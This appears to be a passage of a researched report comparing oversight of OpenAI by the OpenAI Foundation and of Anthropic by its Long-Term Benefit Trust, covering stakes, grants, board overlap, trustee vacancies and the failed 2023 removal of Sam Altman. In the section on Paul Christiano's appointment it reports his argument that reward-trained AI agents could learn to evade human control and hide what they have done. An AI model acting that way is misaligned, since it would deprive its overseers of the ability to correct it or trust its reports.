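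Voting control with little economic stake protects the public only if the mission-holder wants to protect it. A trustee with no stake loses nothing when Anthropic gives up $5 billion, whether to keep a dangerous tool away from criminals or for a project the trustee personally favors. An ordinary owner would lose money on the second decision through a lower share price. With a mission-holder, someone else has to notice the difference and be able to act on it.

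Some companies' charters end a founder's extra votes once the founder's stake falls below a set level, such as 10 percent. This common remedy for controllers with small stakes would make no sense here, because it would immediately end the Trust's voting power and give the Foundation a reason to keep its OpenAI stock instead of selling it to pay for grants.

### Money of one's own

The argument for a large stake is that an owner with its own money can act independently. If the Foundation wanted $10 million to hire outside experts to test a model, it could raise that by selling about one twenty-thousandth of its OpenAI stock. The Trust would have to ask Anthropic for the money, and the experts would be testing Anthropic's own model. Anthropic has agreed to provide reasonable resources, but it would learn from the request what the trustees are worried about.

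A large holding also gives the Foundation some bargaining power beyond its special shares. Other shareholders who want a merger would want its votes, and investors in a new round would want assurance that it won't sell its stock soon afterward. OpenAI also cites the growth of the Foundation's charitable funds as a benefit of the stake, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

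That growth is also the best argument against the stake, because almost all of the Foundation's wealth is stock in the company it's supposed to restrain.

The Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it oversees and the Trust has none, but there are sensible arrangements in between. The Foundation could gradually sell OpenAI shares and put the money into a broad mix of investments. It would keep its Class N shares and most of its wealth, and a delay at OpenAI would cost it less. Anthropic could give the Trust a fixed sum, enough to pay for a few staff and outside tests for ten years, without any claim on profits.

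Both changes have drawbacks. By selling early, the Foundation would miss some of the gains if OpenAI kept growing, and it might have to accept a lower price while OpenAI remains private and its shares have few buyers. A fund for the Trust would probably have to come from Anthropic, at least at first, but money the company had already paid would give it much less influence over the Trust than a budget it could question every time.

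### Grants beside $167 billion

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to the tax filing. That is about 0.025% of its year-end assets. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received its stock only in late October and had very little cash before then.

The Foundation's later plans are a better test. When the recapitalization closed, Taylor announced a $25 billion commitment, with no timetable, to health research and "AI resilience", technical work that helps society withstand the risks of AI. In March 2026 the Foundation made its first full-time hires and said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

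The planned $1 billion is about half a percent of the Foundation's wealth, and at that pace the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. Not For Private Gain pointed out that American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent a year, which would be about $10 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so this rule doesn't apply. Not For Private Gain still called the slow pace surprising, because OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon and money for AI resilience would be most useful before it arrives.

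A slow start has reasonable explanations. A charity with almost no staff can waste a lot of money by hurrying, and the Foundation's wealth is stock that it must sell or borrow against before it can pay a grant. Still, the Foundation plans to spend far less than its wealth would allow.

Selling shares to give money away faster would also reduce the conflict between the Foundation's wealth and its duty to restrain OpenAI. By the same formula used for dilution, if the Foundation sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year for ten years, its stake would fall from 22.3 percent to about 13.4 percent, even if OpenAI issued no new stock. A delay that cost the company $20 billion would then cost the Foundation about $2.7 billion instead of $4.5 billion. People who want the Foundation to give more to charity and people who want it to be stricter about safety therefore both have reason to want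 it to sell.

Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute through their commercial companies.

If OpenAI Group had paid, say, $100 million, the Foundation would have borne about $22 million of the cost as a 22 percent owner, and Microsoft and the other shareholders would have borne the rest. If the Foundation pays the $100 million itself, the other shareholders save about $78 million. The real contribution isn't known, and the program may be a good use of charitable money. But OpenAI's commercial interests could influence the Foundation's grants in this way, even though the Foundation is supposed to control the company.

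### The suppliers that bought into Anthropic

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that seven companies paid another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. With the extra shares that the underwriting banks bought, the total came to nearly $120 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

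Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing power, in some cases through partners. The other two, Micron and TSMC, manufacture for the chip industry as a whole. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion.

Some of this money replaced conditional financing with cash that Anthropic can spend now. Google had already offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions, and its purchase reduced that to $10 billion. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion counts toward that promise.

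None of the seven investors gained a say over the board, because all their new shares are in Class N, which carries almost no votes and which Amazon and Google already held. Amazon, which didn't take part in the private sale, owns 14.6 percent of the company, and Google owns 13.4 percent. The listing therefore spread the profits among many more owners without diluting the Trust's right to elect a majority of the directors or the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote.

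Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through their contracts, which determine when it can draw financing, which deliveries release more money, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, and now owns stock as well. Zinner noted that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But a supplier earns more when its customer trains and sells more models, so a pause is usually against its interests.

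The $117 billion of new cash helps Anthropic resist that pressure for a while. The company had committed to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, so it could hold back a model for a few months without running out of money. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, and it can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing.

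This limits what the Trust's lack of a stake can achieve. The trustees lose nothing when Anthropic's share price falls, but the directors they elect must keep the company able to pay its bills, and a lower share price would make new capital more expensive. To raise $50 billion, a company worth $1 trillion has to give new investors about 4.8 percent of itself, while a company worth $500 billion has to give them about 9.1 percent. Other stockholders would bear that cost and complain to the board.

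OpenAI's suppliers have also invested in the company. In the February round, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. The same day, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon and a deal for computing capacity with Nvidia. Like Anthropic's suppliers, they cannot elect directors.

### Who would pay for a government stake

OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the Trump administration 5 percent of their equity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not said whether its own 5 percent would be newly issued shares or shares given up by existing owners, possibly including the Foundation.

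The choice makes a large difference to the Foundation. The table assumes that the Foundation owns 22.3 percent of a company worth $852 billion and that the government pays nothing.

| Source of the government's 5% | Foundation's stake afterward | Cost to the Foundation | Cost to all other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | 21.2% | $9.5 billion | $33.1 billion |
| The Foundation's own shares | 17.3% | $42.6 billion | Nothing |

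Not For Private Gain objected that taking the shares from the Foundation would give OpenAI an advantage over competitors by sparing its other investors dilution. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's assets would not pay for the stake. The Foundation's directors would struggle to justify such a gift under their duty to the mission, since it would cost far more than the $25 billion they have committed to health and AI resilience.

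Paying with new shares would be fairer, and the Foundation could use its approval rights to keep those shares from weakening its control. Either way, the government would own part of the companies whose safety it may have to regulate, so it would face the same conflict as the Foundation when deciding whether to stop a release.

Anthropic's Trust has no shares of value to hand over, so the cost would fall on the company's investors, founders and employees. The Trust would still elect four of the seven directors.

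## Board overlap, independence and staff

A mission-holder's economic stake affects what a safety delay would cost it. Whether it insists on the delay depends on what the people who cast its votes know, whom else they serve and how much time they have. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company the Foundation controls. Anthropic's trustees hold no posts at Anthropic, but the Trust has had empty seats for most of its existence.

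### Eleven directors, nine on both boards

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed the Foundation's ten directors and found that six had business ties to OpenAI or its market. Paul Christiano became the eleventh director that month.

| Director | Background | Votes on OpenAI Group's board | Business tie on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of the software company Sierra | Yes | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
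| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe platform is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
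| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former Sony executive | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | No, observer | None |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | No, observer | Joined after the list |

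When Kolter became chair of the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Inside Philanthropy still describes Nakasone as a member, and Christiano has since joined. If D'Angelo and Seligman have stayed, three of the committee's five members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano would then need at least one of those three to vote with them to halt a model by majority.

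### Two duties in one person

The nine directors who sit on both boards must serve the nonprofit and its mission as Foundation directors. As OpenAI Group directors they must also weigh stockholders' returns, except on safety and security matters, where the mission-only clause forbids it. Delaware courts expect a director who holds two posts to meet the duties of both in full.

In principle, the overlap should therefore do little harm to safety decisions, because both duties require the same thing, but people find it hard to set aside what they decided in their other role. Suppose the nine shared directors approve a company budget in March that counts on $6 billion of sales from a new model. In May the safety committee asks for a three-month delay, and managers appeal to the Foundation's full board. OpenAI has not made public whether that board can overrule the committee. If it can, nine of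 its eleven members would be ruling on a delay that disrupts a budget they approved.

On other matters the duties can conflict. The Foundation might want thirty of the company's engineers to test models while the company wants them to build products. The Foundation's board has the final say, but nine of its members also sit on the company's board and would be on both sides of the disagreement. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's whole board, those nine would be voting on their own seats.

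Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board to stay informed about it. This usually causes little trouble, because the parent owns the whole subsidiary and both boards want the same result. But outside stockholders own more than 70 percent of OpenAI Group. The Foundation also doesn't need the overlap to stay informed, since Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without voting.

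The restructuring agreements address the conflict mainly through training, which can help directors recognize a conflict but can't remove it. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, directors on both boards must attend a yearly session on the duties they owe to each organization. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so an employee of the company helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee it. Not For Private Gain also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, and OpenAI has not said. When the news outlet CalMatters asked in 2025 what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent, OpenAI did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

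Recusal would be a better remedy. Delaware law lets a board delegate most decisions to a committee of one or more directors, so the Foundation could let Kolter and Christiano alone decide questions on which the other directors have a conflict of interest. Before September 2026, Kolter would have been the committee's only member. The Foundation is not known to have used such a committee.

### Who counts as independent

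The restructuring agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. The memorandum defines an independent director as one who is not an employee or a member of management and has "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". OpenAI Group's board decides whether a director meets the second condition.

In mid-2026, OpenAI's website described every director except Altman as independent, including Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. By that standard, eight of the company's nine directors would now qualify as independent. If all six ties listed by Not For Private Gain counted against independence, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would qualify, two short of a majority.

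The strict count goes too far, because the ties differ a great deal. BNY is a large bank that buys software from many companies, and losing early access to one model would hardly affect Vince, its chief executive. A bank also has a lot to lose from AI that helps criminals break into computer networks, so he might be more cautious than most. Taylor's tie is more of a concern because Sierra sells products built with OpenAI's models, and a delay at OpenAI could hold back his own company.

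Investments in suppliers raise the most direct conflict of interest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under its restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after those agreements. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares in Cerebras. The report also put Altman's stake in the fusion company Helion Energy at about $1.7 billion while OpenAI was in talks to buy power from Helion, and his total holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

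The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. That term is strong if the investors stayed out of the decisions, as the law usually expects. But a director who is recused from the vote on a chip contract still owns the shares when a safety question comes up later. Cerebras earns more when OpenAI trains and runs more models, so a pause in training would reduce its sales.

Stock exchanges developed their independence rules to protect shareholders from managers, so a director can meet them and still have strong reasons to want the company to grow quickly. The Foundation needs directors who could accept slower growth at OpenAI without losing money or business. The memorandum defines independence broadly enough to cover this, but *Not For Private Gain* noted that OpenAI has not disclosed its conflict-of-interest policy or explained how the board judges independence.

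### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and in 2023 became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust. He left the Trust in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. He is probably the only person who has served both the OpenAI Foundation and the Trust.

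The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment on 9 September 2026. He kept his position as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, but will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from every model evaluation, including those of other companies. This keeps an OpenAI director from evaluating OpenAI or its rivals on the government's behalf, but the government can no longer use one of its most experienced specialists for that work.

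In his statement, Christiano also estimated a 4 percent risk of irreversibly losing control of AI within one year. He stressed that his estimates expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He argued that AI able to do all the work of AI research would speed up its own improvement, and that six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argued that because developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, the agents could learn to evade human control and hide what they have done. A rapid acceleration would leave little time to correct this.

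He added that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify. The Foundation said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

The *OpenAI Report Card* criticized Christiano's appointment as looking more like public relations than planning. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a Foundation-only director besides Kolter, and Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline, soon after the Hugging Face breach. In July, with the same obligation pending, OpenAI had put Vélez and Vince on both boards.

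That may be right about the timing, but it does little to explain why OpenAI chose him. If OpenAI had only wanted to meet the requirement, it could have picked a respected person with no strong views about AI, but it picked someone who announced on the day he joined that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. If he later resigned in protest, investors, employees and regulators would notice.

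He still has little formal power, with one vote of eleven on the Foundation's board and none on the company's. He is more likely to have influence on the committee, where he can tell whether a safety test measured the right thing and ask for a better one. Kolter could already do much of this, but two experts can check each other's judgment and divide the work.

### Who does the committee's work

At the trial in May 2026, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, calling it a "grantmaking organization", and said that the company did the research.

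His answer is reasonable about research, since a second research laboratory inside the Foundation would be expensive and probably worse than the company's. But oversight requires a few people who can read the company's test results, notice what is missing and ask for more. Not For Private Gain found it worrying that the Foundation's chair described its role without mentioning oversight.

The full-time staff the Foundation has hired since March 2026 work on grants and general operations. They include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who leads AI resilience grants, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads life sciences grants. Zaremba could understand a safety report, but his job is to make grants. In September 2026 the Foundation still had no chief executive.

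Without staff, the committee has only its members' spare time. If five directors each gave it two days a month, the total would be 120 days a year, about half of one full-time job. In that time they would have to follow every major model, the security of OpenAI's systems and incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, in which agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Borrowing engineers from OpenAI Group would help, but those engineers would eventually go back to working for the managers whose work they had checked.

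OpenAI has not publicly answered questions about staff beyond Taylor's testimony. Not For Private Gain asked that the company's first annual report on its mission include specific numbers on the committee's funding and personnel.

### Anthropic's changing trustees

Founders and investors controlled Anthropic's board when it picked the first five trustees. Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl ran global health and development charities, and Zachary Robinson came from the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, knew the most about AI risk and were the first to leave. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

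| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson, Shah | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | | 4 |

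The Trust has not had all five members since December 2023, and it has had three for more than half of its existence. With three members, two people could form a majority on decisions such as who should join Anthropic's board. The trustees elect new members themselves, so they could have filled the seats sooner.

The newer trustees come from government, law, economics and science. Fontaine worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing effect on national security. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's supreme court. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists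 that advises the US government on defense, and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI.

None of the trustees is an AI safety researcher, though Anthropic's prospectus says the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety as well as national security, public policy and social enterprise. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, wrote before Stubbs joined that the trustees seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but loss of control over AI less well. He noted, though, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

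A trustee's main task is to choose good directors, which requires judgment about people more than knowledge of machine learning. But the trustees must also approve some of Anthropic's risk reports, which are technical arguments. None of the Trust's three directors on the board in October was an AI researcher either. When they have doubts about a test, the experts easiest to consult work for Anthropic.

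The vacancies on the Trust may also help explain why the board seat Jay Kreps left in May 2026 stayed empty for more than four months. For part of that time the Trust had only three members, who were also looking for new trustees.

After about seven months as a trustee, Cuéllar left the Trust and became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees cannot own Anthropic stock, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nothing public suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. Still, requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would make the other trustees more credible when they side with management.

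The founders' direct influence over the Trust's membership has declined, since Shah, now the chair, is the only remaining trustee the company's board picked.

### How the two bodies compare

The Trust is the more independent of the two. Its members do not sit on Anthropic's board and have no share in its profits. Cory Weinberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Anthropic says the pay is only for their time and service. A trustee might not want to lose that income, but the other trustees, not the company, decide each year who stays.

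The Foundation has more technical knowledge than the Trust among the people who oversee safety. The committee that can stop a release includes Kolter and Christiano, who both do AI research, and Nakasone, who ran the military's Cyber Command.

Neither body is known to have its own staff for checking safety work, and most of the people involved have demanding jobs elsewhere. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Fontaine runs a think tank, and Kolter heads a university department. Weinberg reported that trustees often attend Anthropic's board meetings, so they should at least hear about major decisions early. Only the Foundation has the money to hire experts without asking the company.

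The Foundation's directors have also served longer. Seven of the eleven joined in 2024 or earlier, while two of the four trustees have joined since July 2026. Shah has served about 60 percent of the current trustees' combined time in the role. New trustees have fewer loyalties to the company but must learn about it largely from its own managers. Experienced directors know where past problems occurred, though they may have grown used to them.

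D'Angelo has been on OpenAI's nonprofit board since 2018. He and Altman are the only current directors who were on the board in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. The others joined after that decision was reversed.

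## The failed removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit is the only owner meant to enforce AI safety that is known to have dismissed a chief executive. Its board removed Altman on 17 November 2023 and four days later agreed to rehire him. Only one of the directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

### From the dismissal to the return

At the time, the nonprofit governed the commercial company directly, and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive. Its six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors owned no equity in the company. Like Anthropic's trustees today, they stood to lose no money by acting.

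On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board, though they wanted Brockman to stay at the company. The only reason they announced was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, which made it harder for them to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

The directors had not warned Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit that the firing surprised him and that the directors gave him no clear answers, Courthouse News reported.

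Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend. Murati was trying to bring him back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team and offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

The same day, employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as quoted in The Star's *Nearly all of OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft* (2023). Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 signatures, including Murati's and that of Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days before. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board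 stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Many employees also had money at stake. News outlets had reported that the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI would not have fetched that price without its leaders and most of its researchers, so the dismissal threatened a payout that staff expected within weeks.

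On Tuesday 21 November the board gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left it, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. When Altman formally returned eight days later, he wrote in a message to staff, which OpenAI published, that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

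### What the directors had in front of them

Sutskever supplied much of the case against Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, the independent directors asked him to put his concerns in writing. He sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his conduct, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

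Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people involved, including her secondhand account of why Altman had left his previous job. He suggested people for the directors to interview, but did not know whether the directors spoke to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but waited until several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly to Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board. If a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, the board would have split three to three. This gave the directors a reason to hurry, though Sutskever attributed the rush to their inexperience.

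The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and its aftermath for a committee of Taylor and Summers. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

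The directors who replaced the old board commissioned this review, so its criticisms of the old board warrant some caution, though Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed. Its findings in the old board's favor are easier to trust.

Whether Altman deceived the board remains in dispute. At the trial, Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused him under oath of lying or misleading people. Altman replied that he did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. Murati and Sutskever had interests of their own, since both now run competing AI companies. But Sutskever also testified that his remaining OpenAI stock was worth about $7 billion, which makes his accusation somewhat more credible because it could hurt a company in which he still owned a large stake.

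Sutskever also said that Anthropic's leaders held discussions that weekend about taking over OpenAI, and that his fellow directors, especially Toner, were more open to the idea than he was. Toner publicly denied arranging the call and rejected his account of the other directors' views, Marketing AI Institute reported. The talks ended quickly, so the disagreement matters mainly because it shows that the directors had no shared plan for what should follow the dismissal.

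### Whether safety was the reason

WilmerHale found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. No director has identified a model that the board was trying to stop. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the removal had no single cause, and described a pattern in which Altman was not candid and resisted oversight.

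Still, the directors needed honest information about safety, among other things. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, though he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. McCauley testified that she increasingly doubted that the nonprofit was really supervising the company, at a time when she expected safety to become much more important (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

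The board dismissed Altman because it did not trust him, and the mistrust mattered partly because of safety. This limits what we can learn from the episode, since nobody knows how OpenAI's employees would have reacted if the board had shown them a dangerous test result and said that Altman planned to release the model anyway.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

The directors kept their legal authority throughout, and no court, shareholder or official overruled them. At trial, Altman confirmed to a lawyer for OpenAI that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, California Insider reported. Altman had said in an interview that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

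The board controlled OpenAI's name, contracts and models, but not the people who knew how to build the next model. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, and it had the data centers to run it. In 2022 Nadella had pressed for an agreement that would also give OpenAI's "know-how" to Microsoft, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If Microsoft had also hired the staff, it could have rebuilt most of OpenAI outside the nonprofit's control.

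An employee who quits alone loses colleagues and perhaps income. Microsoft's offer removed most of that loss because the whole team could move together. Each new signature also raised the chance that anyone who stayed would be left at an empty company, so even people who doubted Altman had reason to sign. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified that she signed only because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Altman therefore had less support than the 747 signatures suggest.

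According to California Insider, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission. A simplified version of that calculation, with invented values, shows why the directors could start out confident and then give in.

| Outcome | Value to the mission, first director | Value to the mission, second director |
|---|---|---|
| New chief executive, staff stay | 100 | 100 |
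| Altman returns | 60 | 5 |
| Staff leave for Microsoft | 10 | 10 |

If the first director thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the staff will leave, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth 91 on average, compared with 60 for reinstating him. If the chance is 90 percent, refusing is worth only 19. The director should reinstate him once the chance rises above about 44 percent. By Monday night, when 97 percent of employees had signed the letter, the chance looked far higher than 44 percent.

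The second director should never give in, because even an empty OpenAI seems better to that director than one that Altman runs. Toner may have come close to this view. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. At trial, he said he changed sides because otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

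Because the board gave in, nobody learned how many employees would have left. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. She had helped lead the effort to bring Altman back, so she has a reason to remember the danger as severe. Some signatories might have balked at Microsoft's terms, but the directors could have found out only by risking the company.

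Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors, though it had no vote on them. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible board members. WIRED reported that they vetoed at least two and that one later joined the board. Nadella described their input as suggestions.

### What might have changed the result

The board's most obvious mistake was to appoint a successor without knowing what she would do under pressure. Murati had supplied the evidence and had long discussed Altman's leadership with Sutskever, so the directors could reasonably expect her support, but they lost it within a weekend. If they had asked her beforehand whether she would stay through a staff revolt, they could have found someone else or waited.

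Better preparation would also have made a public explanation possible. According to McCauley's testimony, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal an "evil coup". The board could answer only with its phrase about candor. It could hardly publish unchecked accusations, but a few interviews might have confirmed the episode about the safety board, which employees could have judged for themselves. More interviews would have raised the risk of Altman finding out, and Sutskever thought Altman would then have stopped the effort. The directors could have reduced that risk by talking first to the few people with direct knowledge.

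Staff support was harder to win in advance. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Campbell's testimony suggests that some would have accepted a new chief executive if they had trusted that OpenAI would survive under one. That trust required a credible leader, a reason for the change and some assurance about their shares, and the board offered very little of this on the first day.

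More partners would have helped, but they would not have been enough. Like Microsoft, Salesforce was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, with its chief executive, Marc Benioff, courting them, according to Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Without Microsoft's offer, employees could still have left, but they would have scattered among several employers. That would have taken longer and been a much weaker threat, because researchers who wanted to keep working together would have had a reason to stay.

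A trusted successor would probably have made the most difference, by giving employees someone to follow and Microsoft someone to deal with before Altman had a new job.

### The same pressures on today's boards

OpenAI's current structure gives the Foundation a way to avoid this kind of fight. In 2023 the nonprofit had no committee with a recognized power to halt a release, so directors who distrusted the chief executive had few strong measures short of dismissing him. The Safety and Security Committee can now require, for example, three more months of testing without removing anyone, and few employees would quit over that. But this power would not solve the problem the directors faced in 2023, because a committee that cannot trust managers' reports does not know which models to delay.

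OpenAI also depends less on Microsoft now, since Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank have invested large sums. It employs thousands of people, too many for one company to hire over a weekend. But a few dozen leading researchers could still do great damage by leaving, and several rivals have the money and computers to hire them.

Other pressures have grown. Brockman testified that his OpenAI shares were worth around $30 billion, according to WIRED, and many employees hold smaller fortunes in the same stock. The listing planned for 2027 could create the same pressure as the share sale did in 2023, since a dismissal shortly beforehand would put it at risk for staff and investors.

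The Foundation's wealth would be at risk too. In 2023, Toner could argue that losing the company was compatible with the mission without also giving up a charitable fund of almost $200 billion. A director who made that argument now would have to explain to the public why destroying the largest charity in the United States was good for humanity. The two-thirds rule on OpenAI Group's board also makes the vote harder to win.

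At Anthropic, the Trust has no fortune to lose, and with the cash from the listing, the company would not need a rescue from one partner within days. Employees may also have a formal say over one of the Trust's board seats, which would give them a way to object without threatening to quit. But cash does not keep researchers from leaving, and Anthropic's seven founders are a larger and closer group than Altman and Brockman were. Amazon and Google already sell Claude through their cloud services, and either could offer to hire Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's.

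If the company were listed, employees and public investors would also see the share price fall within minutes of a chief executive's dismissal. Federal rules require a listed company to report the departure within four business days but don't require its board to explain the decision, so directors could stay silent, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Neither the Foundation nor the Trust has said whether it has a successor in mind or a plan for explaining a dismissal to staff.

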